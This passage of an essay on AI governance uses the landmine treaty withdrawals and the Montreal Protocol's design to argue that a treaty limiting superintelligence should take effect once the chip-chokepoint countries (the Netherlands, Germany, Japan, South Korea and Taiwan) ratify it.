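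The landmine ban held less well where members came to want the weapon. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need landmines, and all five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Leaving required only six months' notice. A few months later, three of them, including Finland, were among the first signatories of the Call for Control. They may be sincere about AI, but a treaty against superintelligence would have to survive the same kind of fear, with much more at stake.

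The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, was better designed. It took effect only after at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act alone. Members then stopped importing the chemicals from non-members, which gave other countries an economic reason to join. Every UN member now belongs. However, the United States supported the protocol from the start, and chemical companies could develop substitutes, whereas OpenAI has no substitute for superintelligence.

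For AI, a ratification threshold like the Montreal Protocol's would need to be based on which countries control supply chokepoints. An agreement could take effect once the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all ratified it. These five governments are few enough to negotiate directly, and they would notice at once if one of them left. A coalition of thirty governments that mostly buy AI could issue a good appeal but would have little to withhold. Of the five, only Germany and the Netherlands signed the Call for Control at its launch.

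The US-led group Pax Silica already brings all five together, with Taiwan as an observer, and its members would lose a lot by leaving. The five could hardly use it to stop American superintelligence, but they could confer before its meetings and jointly ask Washington for written notice before it next cuts off their access to AI models. Washington would find that harder to refuse than five separate requests, because it set up the group to secure the things these countries sell.
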